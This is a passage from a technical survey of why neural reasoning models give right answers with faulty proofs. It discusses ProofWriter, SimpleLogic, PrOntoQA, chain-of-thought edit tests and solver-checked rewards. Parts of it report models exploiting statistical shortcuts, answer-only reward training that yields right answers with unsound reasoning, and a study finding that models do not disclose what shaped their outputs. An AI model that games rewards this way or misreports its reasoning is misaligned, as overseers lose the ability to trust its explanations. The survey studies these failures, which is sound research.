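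The verifier also helps on EntailmentBank, a set of science proofs written by experts. Yang and colleagues judged 100 generated steps from each of three systems by hand and found 43% valid for an earlier one-pass model, 65% for NLProofS without the search, and 77% with it. The network may still have written a valid step to fit a conclusion it had been given. The verifier checks whether the premises support the conclusion, but has no information about how the network arrived at either.

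### What the connection costs

Iterative ProofWriter derives every conclusion it can from a theory before using the question. A depth-5 theory in the closed world has 9.8 conclusions on average and up to 21, so a run takes about 11 calls to an 11-billion-parameter network, while All-At-Once needs one. The dataset has about 20 questions per theory, and sharing a run among them would make up for the extra calls, but a user with a single question still needs the full run. In a timing test by Sanyal and colleagues, the iterative model took about an hour on questions of any depth. FaiRR, which can use the question to guide its inferences, took between 7 and 28 minutes and was 3.5 times faster on average.

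Every new conclusion also lengthens the input. T5's default limit is 512 tokens, and Tafjord and colleagues report that the iterative model reached it in a few cases even with these small theories. For larger theories, they suggest retrieving only the relevant sentences, but retrieval could miss a needed premise.

The more serious drawback is that mistakes in the derivation now affect the answer. Sanyal and colleagues examined 50 errors from each system and attributed 80% of FaiRR's to stopping too early. All-At-Once avoids this problem because it can label a statement correctly without completing a derivation. At depth 5, its proofs are usually wrong and much worse than FaiRR's, but its label accuracy is almost 20 percentage points higher. It would be the better choice for someone who needed only labels on questions like these.

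## Propositional rule puzzles: right answers from statistical shortcuts

A model that only labels questions is useful as long as its labels stay correct when the questions change. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do, using puzzles even simpler than RuleTaker's. Their model correctly labeled nearly all puzzles from the generator it was trained on, but did little better than chance on deep puzzles from another generator.

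### SimpleLogic and its two generators

The SimpleLogic task uses puzzles about one person, Alice, with a vocabulary of 150 adjectives. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Alice is tender" and rules such as "If tender, then homely", and the model must decide whether a given adjective applies to Alice. The puzzles use the closed-world reading and contain no negation. Each has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, and one to three conditions per rule. Depth ranges from 0 to 6. For a False query, it measures how far a search must go before it fails.

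Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles in two ways. In Rule-Priority, they drew facts and rules at random, then computed the label. In Label-Priority, they first chose which adjectives apply to Alice, then drew facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any puzzle in the space, so a model that had learned to derive conclusions by training on one set should also solve the other.

BERT, a predecessor of PRover's encoder, was trained to output labels without proofs. Each training method used 560,000 puzzles, spread evenly over the depths and split into training, validation and test sets. The table gives answer accuracy in percent.

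| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

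The results in the third row are worse than they look, because always giving the more common label at each depth would match or beat them at almost every depth from 1 on. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) reports label counts for the Rule-Priority test puzzles. About 80% of the puzzles are labeled True at depth 0, but 76% are labeled False at depth 6.

Training BERT on both kinds of puzzle didn't solve the problem. It scored at least 95.6% at every depth on the mixture, but on a variant of Label-Priority with more alternative proofs, its score fell from 98.1% at depth 0 to 55.2% at depth 6.

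### Labeling by counting rules

A tiny example shows how a model can do well without deriving anything. Suppose the only fact is "Alice is smart", the query is "Alice is happy", and the only other adjective is "kind". There are six possible rules with one condition, such as "If smart, then kind". The query is provable if the puzzle includes "If smart, then happy", or both "If smart, then kind" and "If kind, then happy". If a program draws distinct rules at random, the chance that the query is provable depends on how many it draws:

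| Number of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that "happy" is provable | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% |

Someone who answers True when there are three or more rules, and False otherwise, will be right 79% of the time without reading any of the adjectives. This figure assumes that all five rule counts are equally common.

The same pattern appears in the real data, where 49.9% of Rule-Priority puzzles with 38 rules are True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Zhang and colleagues call a quantity like the number of rules a statistical feature. They argue that this one is inherent in the task because adding a rule can create a proof but never destroy one. Their argument depends on the puzzles having no negation, because with negation as failure an extra rule can also remove a conclusion.

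The number of facts and the average number of adjectives per rule also predict the label. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so puzzles with many such rules are less often labeled True.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used the rule count by building a balanced Rule-Priority set in which True and False were about equally common at each count up to 80. BERT trained on the original set scored 88.3% at depth 6 on the balanced puzzles, down from 95.5%. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on Label-Priority puzzles at that depth, compared with 57.3% for the original model.

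BERT used the rule count, but that explains only part of the failure. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other statistical features. Alternatively, BERT may have learned a partial procedure that works for short chains and fails on long ones. The Rule-Priority model still gets 96% right on Label-Priority puzzles at depth 3, which would be surprising if it relied only on counts.

### The cost of removing the cues

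One could try to balance every feature in this way, but the cost rises quickly. Suppose a fraction *p* of puzzles with a certain feature value are True, where *p* is above one half. To keep the same number of puzzles with that value while making half of them False, a generator has to produce

*k* = 0.5 / (1 − *p*)

times as many puzzles, because the False ones are scarce. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are True, so *k* is about 5.5. Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule length raises the True share to 97.5% and *k* to 20. Adding the condition that the puzzle has exactly 58 rules raises them to 99.1% and 55.6.

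These figures cover one combination of three features, and others may be more skewed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all statistical features at once is computationally infeasible, since nobody can list them all. This is a strong argument against filtering random puzzles, but a weaker one against deliberately building puzzles in which these features fail to predict the answer, which researchers later tried.

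### A correct procedure that fits inside BERT

BERT fails despite having enough capacity to solve these puzzles. Zhang and colleagues showed this by setting its weights by hand so that it applies rules in rounds, as a simple theorem prover would.

The first layer turns each rule into three condition slots and a conclusion, with a number for each that records whether the network has proved it. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy ones that are always true. In each later layer, attention compares each condition with the facts and proved conclusions. The condition's number becomes at least 0.8 if there is a match and at most 0.2 if there isn't. The layer then marks the rule's conclusion as proved if the three numbers add up to at least 2.4. Three proved conditions always reach that total, while two proved and one unproved reach at most 2.2.

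A network with *n* layers can handle *n* − 2 steps in this way. The 12-layer version solved every SimpleLogic puzzle and had more layers than it needed. Correct weights therefore exist, but ordinary training didn't produce them. The construction also shows that a model can fully derive an answer without writing out any of the steps, so a missing proof alone doesn't imply a shortcut.

### Does writing the proof help?

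Enström and colleagues added proofs to the SimpleLogic data and trained two systems on the result. Both use BART, a pretrained text-to-text transformer similar in size to BERT.

WP-BART ("whole proof") writes an entire proof followed by TRUE or FALSE. SIP-BART ("symbolic iterative proof") writes one applicable rule at a time. A conventional program applies the rule, adds its conclusion to the facts and returns the updated puzzle to the network. This continues until the network outputs True or False. The loop resembles those of Iterative ProofWriter and FaiRR, except that they use a text search instead of the network to determine when the query has been proved.

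The table gives answer accuracy over all depths, including a repeat of the BERT experiment.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | WP-BART | SIP-BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |
| Label-Priority | Balanced | 72.7 | 81.4 | 99.81 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
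| Rule-Priority | Balanced | 96.4 | 85.5 | 100 |
| Balanced | Label-Priority | 87.5 | 83.2 | 99.99 |
| Balanced | Rule-Priority | 98.8 | 88.7 | 99.98 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 97.9 | 89.9 | 99.99 |

BERT again failed to transfer, although individual accuracies differed a lot between the two studies. For example, BERT trained on Label-Priority data scored 92.5% on depth-1 Rule-Priority puzzles in this run and 66.9% in the original.

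WP-BART writes its proof before its answer, yet it is less accurate than BERT on familiar puzzles and also transfers poorly. On Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 6, the Label-Priority version gets 76.5% of the labels right but recognizes only 3% of the provable queries, because it answers False almost every time and False is usually correct at that depth. Enström and colleagues suggest that it learned to associate depth with False. It may instead fail to find long proofs and default to False, which would produce the same scores.

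They also suspect that WP-BART counts rules, because training on balanced puzzles improved its transfer to Label-Priority from 75.2% to 83.2%. But the version trained on Rule-Priority puzzles does slightly better on balanced puzzles than on Rule-Priority ones, whereas a model that counts rules should do worse, as BERT does. The balanced version also does better in every case, so it may just have trained more successfully.

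SIP-BART's accuracy never drops below 99.8%. Enström and colleagues credit the single-step training, which gives the network a local matching task where the overall rule count is little help. They acknowledge that splitting proofs into steps also gave SIP-BART more training examples, almost 4 million from 840,000 puzzles. SIP-BART's steps also work forward from the facts, while WP-BART learned proofs that work backward from the query. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of taking one step at a time.

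### Four kinds of faulty proof

Enström and colleagues checked the proofs of SIP-BART, their best system, but not those of WP-BART. They call a proof consistent if it has no faulty or missing steps. Between 0.02% and 0.89% of the proofs were inconsistent, depending on the training and test sets, and the errors fell into four types.

| Error | Example | Answer can stay right if | Answer goes wrong if |
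|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existing rule | The network writes "courageous" where the rule has "fearless", or omits the condition "charming" | the run recovers and reaches the correct label | the run ends with the wrong label or none |
| Inapplicable rule | The network treats the conclusion of the last listed rule as a fact, because the facts come next in the input | the program rejects the step and the network continues correctly | the run ends with the wrong label or none |
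| Spurious match | The network proves "adorable" and answers True to a query about "cute" | the query is provable anyway | the query is unprovable |
| Unexhausted search | The network answers False while a rule still applies | the query is unprovable | the remaining rules would prove the query |

The last two errors concern the final label, which is wrong whenever the network assigns a premature True to an unprovable query or a premature False to a provable one. Most unexhausted searches still ended in the right label because the query was unprovable and the network had missed only one rule.

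Errors in the middle of a proof also tended not to change the answer. The version trained on Rule-Priority puzzles wrote 11 inconsistent proofs for the 28,000 balanced test puzzles, and all 11 had correct answers. One was a spurious match, so the network must have stopped too early on a provable query.

The worst case was the Label-Priority version on the same test, with about 249 inconsistent proofs, nearly all due to non-existing rules. It gave only about 53 wrong answers, so at least 196 of the inconsistent proofs came with right answers. These mismatches mostly involve synonyms and dropped conditions and have little to do with the number of rules in a puzzle. The synonym errors probably come from BART's pretraining on ordinary text, where swapping "fearless" for "courageous" is harmless.

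### Building puzzles in which the cues fail

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the transfer test with small transformers trained from scratch. An eight-layer model that outputs only labels scored 87.9% on Rule-Priority puzzles and 56.8% on Label-Priority ones, which confirms the original finding. They also found that the way earlier work balanced its depths left a cue to the label. Unprovable puzzles tended to run out of new conclusions after fewer rounds of rule application, so a model could guess the label from how far the deductions could go.

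They then tried three remedies:

- Paired counterexamples: a program alters a few rules or facts to reverse a puzzle's label while keeping its counts nearly the same.
- Full visibility: every part of the puzzle can draw on every other part, including later ones.
- Joint training: the same network learns both to give a label directly and to write out the steps before a label, but neither output can see the other.

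The pairs reduced the correlation between rule count and label from 0.277 to 0.019 in the Rule-Priority data, and from 0.416 to 0.004 in the Label-Priority data. The models below were all trained on Rule-Priority puzzles, and their scores are for depths up to 6, the deepest in training.

| Training | Label only, Rule-Priority | Label only, Label-Priority | Written steps, Rule-Priority | Written steps, Label-Priority |
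|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedies | 87.9 | 56.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 |
| Pairs only | 55.7 | 58.2 | 99.1 | 94.5 |
| Visibility and joint training | 98.4 | 81.0 | 99.7 | 94.2 |
| All three | 98.4 | 85.7 | 99.9 | 97.4 |
| All three, 128 layers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |

When trained only on the pairs, the label-only model drops almost to chance, even on the same kind of puzzle. According to Vompa and Tammet, this is because the cues had been its only usable learning signal. The model that writes steps improves with the same data, presumably because the steps give it something else to learn from.

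PRover had no clean test of whether learning to write proofs improves the answers. Joint training also comes close to providing one. Across eight pairs of configurations, it raised label-only accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles by an average of 18.9 points, even though the model predicts the answer without access to the written steps.

The 128-layer result partly counters Zhang and colleagues' pessimism by showing that training can produce a model that labels unfamiliar puzzles correctly even when some statistical features remain. The puzzles are still small, and the input tags every word as a fact, condition or conclusion, so the model has less parsing to do. The number of rules that conclude the query still has a correlation of 0.131 with the label, and a model might learn to recognize the altered puzzles and treat them differently. On Label-Priority puzzles of depth 7 to 12, the largest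 model scores 93.2% without written steps and 98.3% with them.

Reliance on cues probably also varies with a model's ability. *JustLogic*, a benchmark of generated deductive questions for large language models, has a flaw that lets a model gain points by matching words. When *JustLogic* (2025) rescored models on questions where matching words can't help, GPT-5.5's lead over the weaker Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points.

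### From shortcuts to mismatched proofs

Zhang and colleagues' BERT writes no proofs, so its results aren't direct evidence of what causes PRover's or ProofWriter's mismatches. Rule counting alone is too inaccurate to explain them. Even at 80 rules, it gives the right label 92.7% of the time, while PRover answers correctly on 98% of the depth-5 questions where its proof doesn't match. RuleTaker theories also have at most nine rules, and many include negation, so rule counting probably predicts labels less accurately there. A combination of cues could do better, as the 99.1% figure for three features suggests.

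Testing on puzzles from a different generator would help separate the explanations. On puzzles where the cues no longer hold, right answers with wrong proofs should become rarer if the labels come from cues, but remain common if the network derives the answer internally and writes the proof down badly. They became much rarer on Birds-Electricity, the nearest existing test for PRover. That fits the shortcut account, but the unfamiliar vocabulary could have disrupted a real derivation just as much.

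Statistical shortcuts explain much less of the answer–proof inconsistency in Iterative ProofWriter and SIP-BART. Both models take their answers from a chain of explicit steps, but they still produce some right answers with faulty proofs.

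## Large language models on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA: editing the reasoning

SIP-BART learned its single steps from almost 4 million training examples. Large language models such as GPT-4 can attempt the same kind of puzzle without such training, using a description of the task or a few solved examples in the prompt. The usual method is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes its reasoning before its answer. The reasoning can then affect the answer, but it doesn't necessarily do so, as with the kinship models.

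These models also give right answers with faulty reasoning, and how often they do so depends on whether they were prompted or trained to do the task. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this mismatch in 6% of cases when GPT-4 was prompted with ProofWriter questions. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), the share was 69% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on logic puzzles by rewarding right answers.

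### PrOntoQA and the misleading step

Saparov and He designed PrOntoQA so that a program could check a model's reasoning. Each theory is a chain of categories, such as "Each cat is a carnivore" and "Carnivores are mammals", and some categories also have properties. The standard version uses invented words like "wumpus" so that a model can't answer from general knowledge. A simple grammar turns the logic into English, and the program uses the same grammar in reverse to turn each step of the model's reasoning back into logic and check it.

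In one puzzle, Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The rules lead from zumpus to tumpus, wumpus, impus and dumpus, and dumpuses are not hot, so the answer is False. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, correctly derived that Alex is a dumpus. It then applied a different rule, that dumpuses are vumpuses. Saparov and He call this a misleading step, meaning a valid step that starts from the gold proof but reaches a conclusion outside it. From vumpus the model reached numpus, where the theory has no further rules. It made one up ("Numpuses are jompuses"), circled back to zumpus, concluded that Alex is feisty, and answered True.

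The proof would still have counted as correct if, after "Alex is a vumpus", the model had returned to the dumpuses and written "Every dumpus is not hot. Alex is not hot. False". The program only checks for an unbroken path of acceptable steps from the theory to the conclusion, and it ignores invalid lines off that path. This standard is looser than requiring every step to follow. InstructGPT did recover on some questions, but it was less likely to do so the longer it had strayed.

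The failed trace also shows how a model can give a correct answer by luck despite faulty reasoning. PrOntoQA decides at random whether to ask about a conclusion or its negation. If the question had been whether Alex is *not* hot, the same circular reasoning would have led to a correct answer of "True".

Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 questions each, with eight solved examples in every prompt. On five-step puzzles with invented words, about 93% of the steps from the largest InstructGPT model were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. When its proofs went wrong, the first error was usually a misleading step. With the theory's rules in the opposite order to the proof, only 54.5% of the proofs met even the most permissive standard. Adding examples of searches that back out of dead ends raised this only to 55%.

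Across the 48 experiments, label accuracy followed the permissive proof scores closely but the strict ones poorly. Saparov and He concluded that label accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning on this task. But they compared scores for whole experiments, and an easy set of questions raises both scores. This comparison can't show whether the correct labels and correct proofs were given for the same questions.

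Saparov and He's first puzzles also had a shortcut. Only one sentence mentioned the property in the question, so whether that sentence contained "not" revealed the label, and InstructGPT scored almost perfectly. They removed the cue by adding a distractor. For a question about whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, the theory might also include the sentence "Every insect is not a vertebrate."

Prompted models have since reached near-perfect accuracy on PrOntoQA's labels. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 of its hardest five-step questions. GPT-4o got 98.8% right without being asked to reason step by step, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers, got 100%.

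### Right answers among faulty traces

Bao and colleagues checked individual questions, which the PrOntoQA comparison didn't do. They read the reasoning of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 200 questions from each of several datasets, including ProofWriter questions of depth 5 and FOLIO, a set of more naturally worded logic questions written by experts. The figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

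| Model and dataset | Both right | Only answer right | Only reasoning right | Both wrong | Right answers among faulty traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ProofWriter | 26.0 | 28.0 | 0 | 46.0 | 38 |
| GPT-4, ProofWriter | 64.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 30.0 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO | 45.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 42.0 | 23 |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 63.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 30.0 | 19 |

Both datasets have three labels, so guessing would get about a third right. When the reasoning is faulty, neither model does much better than that, and GPT-4 does worse. PRover, by contrast, gave the right answer for 98% of its non-matching proofs at depth 5. These prompted models seem to have little of PRover's ability to answer correctly without a correct proof.

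The scoring exaggerates this contrast. Bao and colleagues count reasoning as wrong if it contains a fallacy or a made-up fact, or if it fails to reach the correct answer. A trace that reaches the wrong conclusion, followed by the matching wrong label, is therefore always counted as "both wrong". Requiring the reasoning to reach the correct answer also nearly guarantees the zeros for "only reasoning right".

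Some of the faulty reasoning is just incomplete. In their ProofWriter example, GPT-4 must decide whether Charlie is furry. It correctly derives that he is big, then applies the rule that nice, rough people are kind without first deriving that he is rough, which follows from another rule that all big people are rough. The model's remaining conclusions all follow, and its answer, True, is correct. PrOntoQA's "skip" standard, which lets a model leave out an intermediate conclusion, would probably accept this trace.

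### Negating the end of the reasoning

To see whether the reasoning affects the answer, Bao and colleagues held the question fixed and changed what came before the answer. They used 600 ProofWriter questions and made four kinds of change:

- They replaced the model's reasoning with gold reasoning.
- They negated the last third of the statements in the model's own reasoning.
- They reworded the instruction, for example by addressing the model as a chef or a judge instead of a math teacher.
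- They added a hint that favored a wrong answer, such as "I think the correct option is B".

The first column below shows accuracy with the model's own reasoning, and the others show changes in percentage points. The changes in the last column are relative to accuracy with gold reasoning. "n.s." means the change was not statistically significant.

| Model | Own reasoning | Gold reasoning | Last third negated | Wrong hint, own reasoning | Wrong hint, gold reasoning |
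|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.0 | +25.7 | −9.3 | −1.7 | −13.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | +28.5 | −8.2 | −0.5 (n.s.) | −6.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 40.0 | +13.8 | −2.0 (n.s.) | −28.3 | −48.0 |
| Llama2-70B | 52.5 | +9.2 | −2.5 | −0.8 (n.s.) | −20.8 |

Gold reasoning helps all four models, so they can all use a proof. With a correct derivation directly before the answer, GPT-4 is right 99.3% of the time, but GPT-3.5 is right only 77.7% of the time.

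Negating the end of the reasoning has much less effect. GPT-4's accuracy falls by 8.2 points, from 70.8% to 62.6%. If hardly any wrong answers became right, about 88% of its right answers stayed right. By contrast, when Bao and colleagues changed the numbers in GPT-3.5's reasoning on grade-school math problems, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8%. The same model can therefore depend almost completely on its written steps in one task and only slightly in another.

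Negation was also the most effective test they found for logic questions. Negating statements at the beginning or in the middle made no significant difference. Swapping names or reordering the steps usually led the model to ignore the edited reasoning and start a new line of reasoning.

When a model writes its own trace, an early conclusion can shape the later ones, and those can shape the answer. Negating the early conclusion while leaving the later ones in place blocks this indirect effect, so the result doesn't show that the early steps are post hoc. To test for the effect, one would edit an early step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue.

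FOLIO has no gold reasoning, so only the negation test applies there. On that test, GPT-3.5 lost 9.3 points from 58.8%, and GPT-4 lost 4.9 points from 68.6%. GPT-4's loss wasn't significant, but FOLIO has only 204 questions. On the larger ProofWriter sample, a loss of 2.5 points was significant.

In all these tests, accuracy can miss the effects of an edit. It stays the same if the edit turns as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, or if it only changes one wrong label to another. Reporting how often the answer moved to the label that the edited reasoning supports would be more informative.

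### Four causal structures

Bao and colleagues sorted each pairing of model and task into one of four structures, based on which effects were significant. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the reasoning, and only the reasoning affects the answer. With a common cause, the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. In a full connection, the answer depends on both the instruction and the reasoning, while in isolation it depends on neither.

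| Model | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | full connection | causal chain |
| GPT-4 | full connection | isolation |
| Llama2-7B | full connection | common cause |
| Llama2-70B | full connection | isolation |

The ProofWriter column is more reliable than the FOLIO column. The wrong hint lowered every model's accuracy even with gold reasoning in place, so the answer clearly depends on something besides the reasoning. Rewording the instruction alone lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by another 17.0 points in that setting. In the FOLIO column, "isolation" may only mean that 204 questions were too few to detect an effect.

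These structures also leave out the direct influence of the theory and question on the answer, which matters most for answer–proof inconsistency. The tests keep the theory and question fixed, so they can't detect when an answer comes straight from them. GPT-3.5 could therefore show a causal chain on FOLIO while taking some labels from its reasoning and others directly from the theory.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claiming that a reasoning trace produces the answer. Changing a relevant step should change the answer systematically, and adding the same amount of text without that step's content should not have the same effect. The answer also shouldn't already be fixed in the model's internal state before it writes the steps. Bao and colleagues tested the first condition, with mixed results, but not the other two.

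*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes similar tests on newer models, with hints inserted into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. The traces influenced the outputs, as the title indicates. The queries were general ones with no proof to check, so the result doesn't show how these models would respond to a negated step in a deduction.

### Examples and chat training

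On average across six tasks, solved examples in the prompt strengthened the effect of GPT-3.5's reasoning on its answers and weakened the effect of the instruction. On ProofWriter and FOLIO, however, both effects grew. On ProofWriter, using eight examples instead of none raised the average effect of changing the reasoning from 17.5 to 26.7 points, and the average effect of changing the instruction from 8.1 to 18.1. The improvement in the six-task average comes largely from addition problems.

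They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. On ProofWriter, the average effect of changing the reasoning was 25.4 points for the base model, 19.1 for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and 11.9 for the version further trained on human preferences. On FOLIO, the effects were between 3 and 6 points, and none was significant.

Bao and colleagues conclude that such training weakens the link between reasoning and answer. The ProofWriter figures give limited support for this. Gold reasoning helped the instruction-tuned model slightly more than the base model (37.8 points versus 34.5). The evidence for a weaker link comes from the negation test, where the accuracy loss shrank from 16.3 points to zero. But before the edit, the instruction-tuned model got only 37.7% of the answers right, and the preference-trained model 31.0%. With three labels, both were already near chance, so damaged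 reasoning could hardly lower their scores. Neither model was trained specifically on rule puzzles, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of fine-tuning on them.

### Checking with a solver

Reading traces by hand limits a study to a few hundred questions. Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, automated the check with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A language model first translates the text into logic. Z3 then tests the premises *p* with the conclusion *q* negated:

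*p* implies *q* exactly when *p* ∧ ¬*q* is unsatisfiable

On 200 open-world ProofWriter questions, all either of depth 5 or Unknown, FoVer labeled 95.5% correctly with GPT-4o as the translator and 94.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same models got 43.5% and 54.5% when they reasoned in English. These scores measure only answers, because in this test the language model translates the theory and the question and writes no proof to check. As in Iterative ProofWriter, the answers depend on a derivation, but here Z3 performs the deduction.

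Most of FoVer's errors were translations that wouldn't run, which made up 3.0% of GPT-4o's translations and 4.5% of Claude's. In an earlier system, Logic-LM, only 50.5% of GPT-4o's translations and 56.0% of Claude's ran, mainly because the models used a direct negation operator that the target language doesn't have. Pei and colleagues also let the translator add common knowledge, which lowered the share of FoVer's translations that ran to 91.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for Claude. ProofWriter's theories are arbitrary, so they often contradict what is true of the world.

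In all the remaining errors, the dataset's label was Unknown but Z3 found the statement True or False. Pei and colleagues examined a few such cases by hand and judged Z3 to be right. A likely cause is that ProofWriter's program applies rules only forwards. Given "If someone is blue then they are kind" and "Dave is not kind", Z3 can infer that Dave is not blue, but ProofWriter's program would label that statement Unknown. A model that reasoned like Z3 would write a sound proof and have its answer marked wrong. When Pei and colleagues scored every question about each theory, about a fifth of the theories that ran had at least one disagreement of this kind.

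FoVer is much less accurate at its intended job, checking reasoning that models wrote in ordinary English. With common knowledge added, the GPT-4o version agreed with human judges on 59.2% of traces from one question set and 74.2% from another. Asking GPT-4o directly for a verdict gave 79.2% and 55.0% agreement, respectively. Between 19% and 28% of the translations failed to run. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that translates each step separately and uses Z3 to test it against what came before. This can locate the faulty step, but each translation can introduce an error.

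### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Chen and colleagues used a solver during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ProverQA, a program-generated set of logic puzzles, with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes many solutions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. One version of the model was rewarded only for its answer. The other had to list each step's premises, rule and conclusion in a fixed format so that the solver could check it. Its right answers earned 1.0 if every step passed and 0.3 if any step failed.

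The table gives results on the hard puzzles, in percent. The last column is derived.

| Reward | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning | Right answer, unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 69.3 |
| Answer and verified steps | 93.0 | 76.1 | 16.9 |

When the model was rewarded only for its answers, about three-quarters of its correct answers had unsound reasoning. This mismatch was twice PRover's at depth 5, even though here the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. The model must have either reached its answers some other way or made errors that didn't affect them. Checking the reasoning steps removed most of the mismatch without lowering answer accuracy.

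The language model GPT-OSS-120B judged soundness, because the formal steps may not cover everything in the written reasoning. The exact percentages therefore depend on how strict this judge is, but a 54-point gap between two versions of the same model is unlikely to come from the judge alone.

The step reward makes valid reasoning more common but does not make that reasoning the cause of the answer. It applies to finished solutions, so a model that chose a label internally before writing a valid proof for it would receive the full reward. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes a format in which the last step's conclusion must match the chosen answer. This prevents the last step from openly contradicting the answer, but the model could still have chosen the answer first.

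Step rewards can also encourage padding, because a restated premise is always valid. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) defines a step as novel only if it neither repeats a premise nor follows from the steps already accepted. Unknown verdicts remain a problem, as "None" was in ProofWriter. When the verdict is Unknown, the reward in *VeriLogic* (2026) gives no credit for a proof and only checks whether the verdict is correct and agrees with the final answer.

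Fine-tuning on written solutions produces a milder version of the same split between label accuracy and proof quality. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on solutions to logic puzzles, some in plain English and some in symbols. Their PrOntoQA puzzles had three steps in training and five in testing. English solutions were best for labels, raising Llama's accuracy from 64.6% to 99.6% and Qwen's from 90.6% to 97.4%. One of the symbolic formats lowered Qwen's accuracy to 61.4%, but the symbolic formats produced cleaner proofs, with more steps that apply a single rule.

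### Steps that a model rejects

Current reasoning models score well on labels even for long deductions. GPT-5.5 gets 84% of labels right on the largest proofs in *JustLogic*, but label accuracy doesn't measure whether the model's proofs are valid.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, dropped the label and had 24 models write proofs in a small formal language. A program checks each proof and finds the first real error, while tolerating minor slips of notation. On one of the simpler tasks, GPT-4.1 wrote correct proofs for 35% of the problems, DeepSeek 3.1 for 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 94%. On MATH 500, a set of math problems scored by final answer, the same three models scored 87.6%, 91.5% and 91%. Models with similar answer scores can thus differ widely in proof-writing ability, though the two tests use different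 problems and so don't show a mismatch between answer and proof on the same question.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid step and then reject the same inference when given it alone. All-At-Once ProofWriter showed a related inconsistency when it rejected steps in its own correct proofs. A model that can recognize a valid step may therefore still have used invalid ones to reach its answer.

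### Models trained only on rule puzzles

Some of these results do not apply to the smaller models from earlier sections. PRover and ProofWriter take a theory and usually a question as input, so hints and reworded instructions have no counterpart there. General knowledge also matters less for the smaller models. InstructGPT did much better when PrOntoQA's categories matched the real world, and it sometimes skipped steps that it could fill in from general knowledge, whereas a small transformer trained from scratch on kinship puzzles has learned only the relations in its training data.

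At proof lengths seen in training, the kinship models also answered better when given a gold proof, so the ability to use a proof doesn't depend on model size or broad pretraining. At unfamiliar lengths, the models trained on short proofs did worse with gold proofs, but GPT-4 did not have this problem with five-step ProofWriter reasoning.

The result from answer-only rewards is the most likely to generalize, because when training scores only the label, nothing in it favors valid steps, whatever the model's size. But answer-only rewards can't explain the faulty proofs of PRover and ProofWriter, since both learned from gold proofs.

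## Training on wrong reasoning steps: mazes, question answering and school arithmetic

Researchers can test whether the steps in a trace matter by keeping each training problem and its correct answer but replacing the trace between them with an invalid or irrelevant one. In the Charlie example, the model might learn to write a proof about a rough cow and then answer True. If a model trained this way does much worse on new problems than one trained on valid traces, the valid content was helping. The comparison also needs a third model, trained on answers alone, to show whether traces help at all.

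If a model succeeds after training on wrong steps, then valid steps aren't necessary for success, but a model trained on valid steps may still use them. The same limit applies to the no-proof control in the kinship experiments.

Three studies have used the design, on mazes, question answering and school arithmetic. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University is a coauthor of all three, so they aren't fully independent.

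### Mazes and search logs

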